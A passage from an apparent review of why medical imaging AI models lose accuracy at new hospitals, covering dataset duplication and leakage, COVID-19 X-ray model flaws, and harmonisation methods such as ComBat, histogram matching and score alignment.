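| Stage of the review | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search of papers from January 1 to October 3, 2020 | 2,212 |
| Duplicates removed | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
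| Relevant full text | 319 |
| Methods described in enough detail | 61 |

The reviewers found that none of the models in the 61 papers was of potential clinical use. They rated 54 papers at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and could not rule out bias in the other seven. The 258 papers rejected at the last stage did not necessarily have worse models, because at that stage the reviewers judged only the description of the methods. Deep learning papers most often failed because they didn't explain how the researchers had chosen the final model (61% of those rejected) or prepared the images (58%).

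Many of the faults came from how researchers had assembled their images. Images of sick and healthy patients often came from different sources, and DeGrave and colleagues showed that a network trained on such data could learn shortcuts. In 16 of the 61 papers, the comparison group included images from an archive of children aged one to five with pneumonia, often without any mention of their ages. If the COVID-19 patients are adults, a network can separate the two groups by recognising children.

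Several public COVID-19 collections let anyone upload an image without proof that the patient had the disease. Other images came from journal articles, which tend to show severe or unusual cases. A network trained on these images might miss the milder cases that hospitals most need help detecting.

Roberts and colleagues also warn that a research community can overfit a public archive, even if each group keeps its test images separate from its training images. Suppose 50 groups try different designs on the same test images, and later groups build on whichever scored best. Some designs will suit those images by luck, so published scores can rise faster than accuracy on new patients.

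Only 13 of the 61 papers reported an external test. In one of those 13, the "external" collection contained both training sets.

### Copied and merged archives

Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein datasets" for datasets assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. One combined several COVID-19 datasets, even though one of them already contained another. A researcher who trains on one component and tests on the merged dataset may wrongly believe that the two are independent.

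Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024), in *Copycats*, searched for copies of well-known archives on Kaggle. The table shows what they found in October 2024.

| Archive | Copies on Kaggle | Size of original | Total size of copies | Copies with any description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 47 | 42 GB | 655 GB | 98% |
| CheXpert | 47 | 440 GB | 342 GB | 11% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 13 | 554 GB | 62 GB | 23% |
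| ADNI | 70 | not available | 803 GB | 40% |
| OASIS | 53 | 35 GB (two of its four series) | 658 GB | 15% |

These counts are approximate. The researchers searched by name, so they would have missed copies under unrelated names, but they also counted some merged collections and a few trained models. Many copies are much smaller than the original. For CheXpert, people mostly share an 11 GB version with reduced images. MIMIC-CXR has a use agreement and ADNI requires an application, so some copies may break the original terms.

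Kaggle also had 24 versions of the INbreast mammograms, and the description of one reads "I'm just uploading here this data as a backup". The site's automatic quality score does little to help users choose between copies, because a collection can get full marks for documentation even if its owner lists the source only as "uses internet sources" and says they will never update it.

Even a careful researcher could miss an overlap between training and test images. Suppose a group trains a network on ChestX-ray14 and runs an external test on a second collection of chest X-rays. Some images in the second collection came from ChestX-ray14, but its makers shrank them, renamed the files and left out the patient numbers. A search for matching file names or identical files would not find these copies, so the group would have to compare what the images show.

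If a share s of the external images also appeared in training, then:

measured accuracy = s × (accuracy on images seen in training) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on new images)

If a network was trained on 30% of the images in an external test set, and it classifies 99% of those images and 75% of the new ones correctly, its measured accuracy is about 82%. With an internal accuracy of 85%, it appears to lose 3 percentage points at the new site, but it actually loses 10 on new images.

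Copying can also inflate internal scores. When a copy has no patient numbers, as with the OASIS slices from Kaggle, researchers can't ensure that each person's images are only in the training set or only in the test set. Some original archives have the same problem. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that only six of ten popular medical archives clearly identified which images belonged to which patient.

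*Solve the Missing First Step* (2026) gathered about 220 public medical datasets for a benchmark and removed duplicates and versions that overlapped heavily. Jiménez-Sánchez and others (2025) built a public website that links medical archives to later research about them, which could help users learn of known faults before they start training.

### Why published losses may be too small or too large

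Selective publication probably makes the average loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. A developer whose model fails at a second hospital may leave out that test or never publish. In the foundation model review, 49 studies compared a new foundation model with other pretrained models. The new model did better on all or nearly all tasks in 46 studies and on some tasks in the other three. In another 57 comparisons, with models built for a single task, the foundation model was never outright worse.

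This record is one-sided partly because Vergara-Richart and colleagues excluded papers that only compared existing models, which left out the independent tests most likely to reveal a weakness. In one such test, the Alzheimer's reproducibility study, one design fell far short of its published accuracy.

Researchers also tend to use whichever outside images they can get. The study with the largest gain in the review by Yu and colleagues used a public breast ultrasound set with very straightforward cases. A convenient archive can also make the loss look too large, if its labels are poor or if it contains scanned film and the model is meant for digital images.

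Archived images also can't show how a model performs during patient care. Only three of the 83 studies collected any data prospectively, by planning the study before enrolling patients. An earlier Korean review, described in Health Imaging's *A majority of AI studies don't adequately validate methods*, found that none of 31 studies had all three of prospective data, several institutions and a suitable group of patients.

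### What authors should disclose about sites and dates

Better reporting would make it easier to tell how independent an external test was. Authors who follow TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, describe the sources of their development and test data separately. They give the number and location of the centres and the dates when patients entered the study. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, also covers where and when researchers found patients, and what patients in each part of the data were like.

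Authors often leave out some of this information. In the fetal ultrasound review, the median study met 64% of the TRIPOD+AI items and 71% of the CLAIM items. These figures cover each whole checklist, so they don't show how many authors gave sites and dates. Of the 37 deep learning papers that passed the COVID-19 review's quality check, 26 did not report the age, sex or other characteristics of the patients in each part of the data.

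Researchers who use a public archive can report only the image details that its curators released. For example, they cannot give exact years for MIMIC-CXR images or name the machines that took the ChestX-ray14 images. But they can state which version they used or when they downloaded it, as Roberts and colleagues recommend, because curators sometimes change the images or labels after release.

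## What happens when researchers try to remove the site differences

Most published tests cannot show which difference between two hospitals lowered a model's accuracy. Attempts to remove these differences provide some evidence, because each one targets a particular cause. If researchers make images from two scanners look alike and accuracy recovers, the difference between the scanners probably caused the drop. If accuracy doesn't recover, either something else caused the drop or the correction also removed useful information.

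### Shifting and scaling measurements with ComBat

ComBat is one of the most widely used harmonisation methods for brain MRI. It corrects measurements that software has extracted from the scans, such as the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It assumes that each site changes a measurement in two ways, by adding a fixed amount and by stretching or compressing the spread. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, give a formula that simplifies to this for a single measurement:

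corrected value = (y − e − γ) ÷ δ + e

Here y is the measured value, e is the value expected for someone of that age and sex, γ is the site's shift and δ is its scale. Suppose the expected thickness is 2.40 mm, and one site's scanner adds 0.10 mm and stretches the spread by a factor of 1.25. A measurement of 2.60 mm becomes (2.60 − 2.40 − 0.10) ÷ 1.25 + 2.40, or 2.48 mm.

Shifting and rescaling measurements, as ComBat does, cannot correct every difference. In *Neuroharmony*, some differences between scanners remained after ComBat was applied to data from 15,026 healthy people and 62 scanners. This was probably because the volumes of certain brain regions had a distribution with two peaks, which shifting and stretching cannot merge into one. ComBat also works poorly on whole images. In *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, a version of it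 blurred 3D scans and produced abnormal patterns of brightness, so the researchers did not use those scans for classification.

### How ComBat can erase a disease

ComBat removes any average difference between sites that age, sex and the other listed variables do not explain. If one site has most of the patients with the disease, part of that difference comes from the disease itself, and ComBat removes that part too.

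Suppose the cortex is 2.40 mm thick in healthy people and 2.20 mm in people with dementia, and two hospitals have identical scanners. Hospital A scans 100 patients and 10 controls, and hospital B scans 10 patients and 100 controls. The average thickness is 2.22 mm at A and 2.38 mm at B. ComBat moves both averages to 2.30 mm, which puts A's patients at 2.28 mm and B's controls at 2.32 mm. Across both hospitals, the gap between patients and controls shrinks from 0.20 mm to about 0.07 mm.

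Researchers can prevent this by including the diagnosis when they calculate the expected value e. But they then need every test patient's diagnosis to process the scan. In the first example, a measurement of 2.60 mm became 2.48 mm for a healthy person. With a dementia label, e is 2.20 mm and the same measurement becomes 2.44 mm, so the corrected data contain information about the diagnosis that the model is supposed to predict.

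Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) tested both problems on two ADNI sites in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*. They first used the same 100-to-10 split as the example, then a set with equal numbers of patients and controls at each site. The table gives AUCs for separating people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment from healthy controls.

| Harmonisation | Patients mostly at one site | Patients and controls balanced at each site |
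|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ComBat without the diagnosis | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ComBat with the diagnosis, fitted on training data | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ComBat with the diagnosis, fitted on all data | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| PrettYharmonize | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The balanced set is a fairer test than the first column, and no method improved on simply pooling the data in that set. In the first column, ComBat appears to help if it preserves the diagnosis and to do great damage if it does not, but site differences may explain part of this pattern. With the first column's split, knowing only which site a person came from would give an AUC of 0.91, by the same formula that explained the pneumonia results. The score of 0.81 without harmonisation may therefore depend heavily on site, and some of the fall to 0.64 may come from losing that shortcut. The two columns come from different groups of people, so the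 exact difference between them means little.

Nieto and colleagues tested age prediction on four combined collections of healthy people whose age ranges did not overlap. When age was not listed as a variable, ComBat removed the signs of ageing. The model then predicted roughly the average age for everyone, and its mean error rose from 6.2 years to 15.9. When the collections covered the same ages, the error was between 6.0 and 6.3 years with every harmonisation method and with none.

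The researchers' own method, PrettYharmonize, is designed to preserve diagnostic differences between scans without using the test labels. It corrects each test scan twice, once as if the person were a patient and once as if they were healthy. One model makes a prediction from each version, and a second model combines the two predictions. On simulated data in which only the site predicted the label, the method removed most of this false signal, lowering accuracy from 75–83% to 52–59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It did not improve diagnosis in the balanced ADNI set.

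Another option is to fit ComBat only on the healthy controls at each site. *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification* describes this approach for autism. In the dementia example, controls average 2.40 mm at both hospitals, so ComBat would correctly estimate no shift between them. The approach requires enough controls at every site, and hospital A has only ten.

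### Fitting the correction on test data

Even without using diagnoses, researchers can leak information from the test set into training if they fit ComBat on the whole collection before splitting it. Marzi and colleagues measured this leakage with simulated data from 3, 10 or 36 sites. They harmonised the data and then trained a classifier to identify the site, so a low score looks like successful harmonisation. The table gives the classifier's balanced accuracy for cortical thickness. The last column is for data not used to fit ComBat or train the classifier.

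| Sites | People per site | Guessing | ComBat fitted on all data | ComBat fitted on training data | Separate test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 0.333 | 0.253 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 250 | 0.333 | 0.288 | 0.320 | 0.321 |
| 36 | 25 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| 36 | 250 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

When ComBat was fitted on all the data, the classifier did worse than guessing at identifying people's sites. A likely reason is that ComBat makes the average of each site's training and test people combined match a common average. If a site's 20 training people are 0.01 mm above that average, its 5 test people have to be 0.04 mm below it. A classifier that has learned that the site's values are slightly high will then assign the site's test people to other sites. The effect is strongest in small samples, and many imaging studies have only 25 to 100 people per site.

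Marzi and colleagues also studied real scans of 1,787 healthy people from 36 sites (the abstract gives 1,740). They report that harmonisation removed or reduced the site differences, and that fitting it on all the data affected the apparent accuracy of age prediction. They wrote software that fits ComBat on the training data alone, but they list age among the variables that ComBat preserves. If they also preserved age when predicting it, the software needed each test person's age to correct that person's scan, which is the leak that Nieto and colleagues describe.

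Some researchers now avoid the first kind of leak by estimating the correction from training data only, then applying it to held-out people, as *Early detection of Alzheimer's disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning* describes. But this method still requires training scans from every site in the test set, because ComBat has no values of γ and δ for a new hospital. *Neuroharmony* addresses this by training a model to predict ComBat's corrections from characteristics of the image.

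### Matching the greys in mammograms

Histogram matching changes a mammogram's pixel values so that their distribution matches that of a reference image. It replaces each value with the one that has the same share of pixels at or below it in the reference image. For example, if 40% of the mammogram's pixels are at 900 or below, and 40% of the reference image's pixels are at 700 or below, the software changes 900 to 700.

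When researchers match the brightness levels of one mammogram to those of another, the black background can ruin the result. If the background fills 60% of the first image and 75% of the reference, the match would also turn the darkest part of the breast black. That part makes up 15% of the image and more than a third of the breast. For *LUMINA*, the collection from Istanbul, Pan and colleagues therefore counted only the pixels inside the breast. They matched every image to the style of the machines that used lower-energy X-rays, and their charts show better results for diagnosing cancer, grading suspicion and classifying breast density. But the training and test images came from the same hospital and machines.

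In August 2026, the group tested the idea on other archives. Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *BreastMammo and DenseMammo*, used matching to create extra training images instead of making all images look the same. They took a random reference image from the other of their two training archives and blended the matched version with the original:

new image = α × matched image + (1 − α) × original image

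Each case had four extra versions in increasingly different styles, with α set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The network had to give all of them the same label, so exact brightness became a less reliable clue. The table gives AUCs for classifying breast density on two archives that supplied no training images.

| Test archive | Ordinary training | With matched images |
|---|---|---|
| TNMammo | 0.835 | 0.864 |
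| LUMINA | 0.817 | 0.861 |

On internal tests, the same kind of network scored 0.955 on one training archive and 0.983 on the other. Matching therefore recovered roughly a fifth to a third of the loss on new archives. Differences in brightness and contrast probably caused at least that share of the loss, and the rest must have other causes or need a different correction.

Density is hard to preserve with this method because a dense breast has more bright tissue, and giving it the greys of a fatty breast changes the feature that the label describes. The results improved anyway, perhaps because the network learned to use the arrangement of the tissue. Neither external test covered cancer, and the method might affect small, faint tumours differently.

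### Redrawing brain scans

Generative methods can change more than an image's grey levels. In *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) trained networks to split each brain scan into a map of its anatomy and a code for its appearance. Using several scans of the same person taken with different MRI sequences, the networks had to reconstruct one scan from its own appearance code and the anatomy map of another. A researcher can then combine a patient's anatomy map with a chosen scanner's appearance code, or train a classifier directly on the anatomy maps.

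The researchers tried the second option on ADNI scans, training an Alzheimer's classifier on scans from Siemens machines and testing it on scans from GE machines. Balanced accuracy was 0.60 with the original scans and 0.65 with the anatomy maps, a difference that could be due to chance. When the training and test scans came from the same make of scanner, the maps improved accuracy by about 12%, a statistically significant gain. The maps may therefore have made Alzheimer's easier to learn in general, without specifically reducing the accuracy lost between manufacturers. All the participants came from ADNI, so the test did not include a change in recruitment or diagnostic criteria.

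A network that redraws a scan might also remove or invent signs of disease. To check for this, Avci and colleagues trained a program on scans from one centre to outline small bright patches in the brain's white matter, then applied it to redrawn scans from other centres. Its accuracy on scans redrawn with their own method was similar to or higher than on the original scans, but with two older methods it fell substantially for several pairs of centres.

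### Training on more sites

A network trained on scans from many scanners may learn to ignore the differences between them. Svanera, Signoroni and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting the Scanner Effect in Brain MRI Segmentation*, tested this on a network that outlines brain tissues. They kept the number of training scans at 1,049 and varied how many datasets those scans came from, between 1 and 70. The gap between internal and external results shrank as the number of datasets rose, and had almost disappeared by 70. Because the number of scans was fixed, the improvement must have come from their variety.

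Svanera and colleagues then trained a separate network on each of four large single-site datasets, and each did significantly worse on the other three datasets than on its own. Networks trained on 69 datasets did almost as well on a seventieth, which had supplied no training scans, as the network trained on that dataset alone. The team also ran their final model on 94 scans of one man, taken on 15 scanner models in 33 places over about 17 years, and the outlines were similarly accurate across the machines. The man's brain was the same apart from ageing, so this is good evidence that the network had become robust to acquisition shift.

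Site differences are harder to deal with in diagnosis than in brain segmentation. FreeSurfer, a single program, had drawn the reference outlines for almost every brain scan, so the labelling rule did not change between sites. Every brain also contains the same tissues, so a network could not use the site to predict whether a tissue was present. In diagnostic archives, a network can use the site to predict the label, and adding cancer images from elsewhere to the Newfoundland training images made that screening model worse.

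### Pretraining on two archives and penalising site information

In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer* (April 2026), Bouaziz and Chebouba pretrained a network for pneumonia detection on two hospitals' archives, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, without using diagnosis labels. They made two cropped and rotated versions of each X-ray and trained the network to produce similar features for versions of the same X-ray and different features for different X-rays. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features, using ChestX-ray14's pneumonia labels.

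They also trained an adversarial version, in which a small extra classifier learned to identify the archive from the network's features while the program adjusted the network's weights to make this classifier worse. The table gives averages over three training runs, and its AUCs are for images from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pneumonia competition.

| Network | AUC for pneumonia | Accuracy at identifying the archive |
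|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on both archives | 0.780 (SD 0.020) | 98.9% |
| With the adversarial penalty | 0.724 (SD 0.096) | 85.0% |

A network pretrained only on everyday photographs had an AUC of 0.674. In wider tests that held out each of the three collections in turn, pretraining on the other two raised the AUC by about 0.095. The adversarial penalty removed some information about the source, but the AUC was lower on average and varied much more between runs. Bouaziz and Chebouba attribute the improvement in transfer to multi-site pretraining.

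The design does not fully support this conclusion. The researchers did not compare pretraining on two archives with pretraining on the same number of images from one, so the gain may come from pretraining on X-rays instead of photographs. The RSNA images also came from a hospital used in pretraining, because the competition's organisers took them from ChestX-ray14 and had radiologists relabel them. Of the three held-out collections, only CheXpert came from a hospital that had supplied no pretraining images, and its test images included just eight cases of pneumonia.

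The adversarial result fits a wider pattern in which removing site information has little effect on other predictions. Two generative MRI methods, one by Avci and colleagues and the other by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), removed site information with little effect on predictions of healthy people's ages. *Unified Multi-Site Multi-Sequence Brain MRI Harmonization Enriched by Biomedical Semantic Style* describes the second method, a network that rebuilds each scan from noise, guided by the edges in the original to keep the anatomy the same.

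| Method | Accuracy at identifying the site, before and after | Mean error in predicted age, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Avci and colleagues | 79%, 42% | 8.80 years, 8.89 years |
| Wu and colleagues | 34%, 15% | 5.30 years, 5.22 years |

How well a classifier can identify the site is an imperfect measure of success, since Islam and colleagues could defeat a site classifier by blurring the scans. Even so, large falls in site-identification scores came with almost no change in age prediction. In tests by Wu and colleagues, two older generative methods made age prediction worse, raising the mean error to 6.6 and 7.3 years.

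### Realigning a model's scores

Unsupervised Prediction Alignment leaves the images and the network as they are and corrects only the scores. Roschewitz and colleagues proposed it for cases where a new scanner shifts a model's scores but the model still ranks patients well. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on images from the old scanner and the new one, and calculate what share of each group's scores is at or below each value.
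2. Draw straight lines between matching points, so that a score at the 90th percentile on the new scanner becomes the score at the 90th percentile on the old one.
3. Convert every later score from the new scanner in this way, and keep the old threshold.

Suppose the scores are distributed like this:

| Share of scores at or below this value | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
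| 90% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the model flags 5% of women imaged on the old scanner and about 20% of those imaged on the new one. Alignment converts the new scanner's scores to the old scanner's scale, so 0.70 becomes 0.40 and 0.80 becomes 0.60. A score of 0.75, halfway between the two, becomes 0.50, and the model no longer flags that woman. After alignment, the model flags 5% of women on the new scanner as well.

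Alignment more than doubled the Youden index on the Hungarian scanner. Because it leaves the AUC unchanged, all of that gain must have come from correcting the position of the scores. On the other two scanners, made by Siemens and GE, the index hardly changed (0.599 to 0.594 and 0.644 to 0.640), but the balance between sensitivity and specificity improved. The index can stay the same when this balance changes, because 95% sensitivity with 65% specificity gives the same value as 80% for both.

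Alignment also restored the model's calibration to nearly its original level. The average gap between the model's scores and actual cancer rates was 0.13 on the original scanner, 0.29 on the Hungarian one and 0.14 after alignment. About 250 examinations from a new scanner were enough for alignment to give good results.

Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated changes over time. In one simulation, a clinic examining 250 women a week gradually replaced its scanner. In another, the clinic kept its scanner, but a software update suddenly made the images sharper. The program recalculated the alignment separately for each scanner, using the previous two weeks of images. This kept sensitivity and specificity close to the intended balance in both simulations, although the correction lagged briefly after the software update.

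The method assumes that both scanners image a similar mix of cases. Suppose a model runs on 10,000 women, of whom 2% (200) have cancer. It flags 650 women, 160 with cancer and 490 healthy. The model is then used at a clinic with an identical scanner, where 10% of the 10,000 women (1,000) have cancer. Without alignment, it would find about 800 of these cancers. Alignment forces it to flag 650 women again, so it can find at most 650 cancers, and sensitivity falls from 80% to at most 65%.

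If the clinic knows its new disease rate, it can resample the old scores to match that rate before aligning. If nobody knows why the scores have changed, Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction. They suggest monitoring patients' characteristics alongside the scores and waiting a few days before correcting a change, so staff can look for other causes.

### Which shifts each repair can correct

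The correction methods mostly address acquisition shift. The last column shows to what extent each was tested on a site whose data were not used to develop the model.

| Repair | Acquisition | Population | Prevalence | Annotation | Tested on a new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComBat | Shift and scale of measurements | Only preserves effects of listed variables | Can erase disease signal | No | No, needs data from each site |
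| Histogram matching | Brightness and contrast | No | No | No | Yes, for breast density |
| Generative MRI | Contrast and other aspects of appearance | No | No | No | New manufacturer within ADNI, for diagnosis |
| More training sites | Yes, if scanners are varied | Yes, if patients are varied | Can create a shortcut | Can mix different rules | Yes, for outlining tissue |
| Adversarial training | Partly | Can erase real differences | Can erase disease signal | No | Barely, with eight pneumonia cases |
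| Score alignment | Shifted scores only | No | Only if the new rate is known | No | Yes, for breast cancer, using unlabelled images from the site |

No method in the table can correct annotation shift, because they all use the archives' labels unchanged. If two hospitals use "pneumonia" for different findings, making their X-rays look identical would still leave a network training on similar images with conflicting labels.
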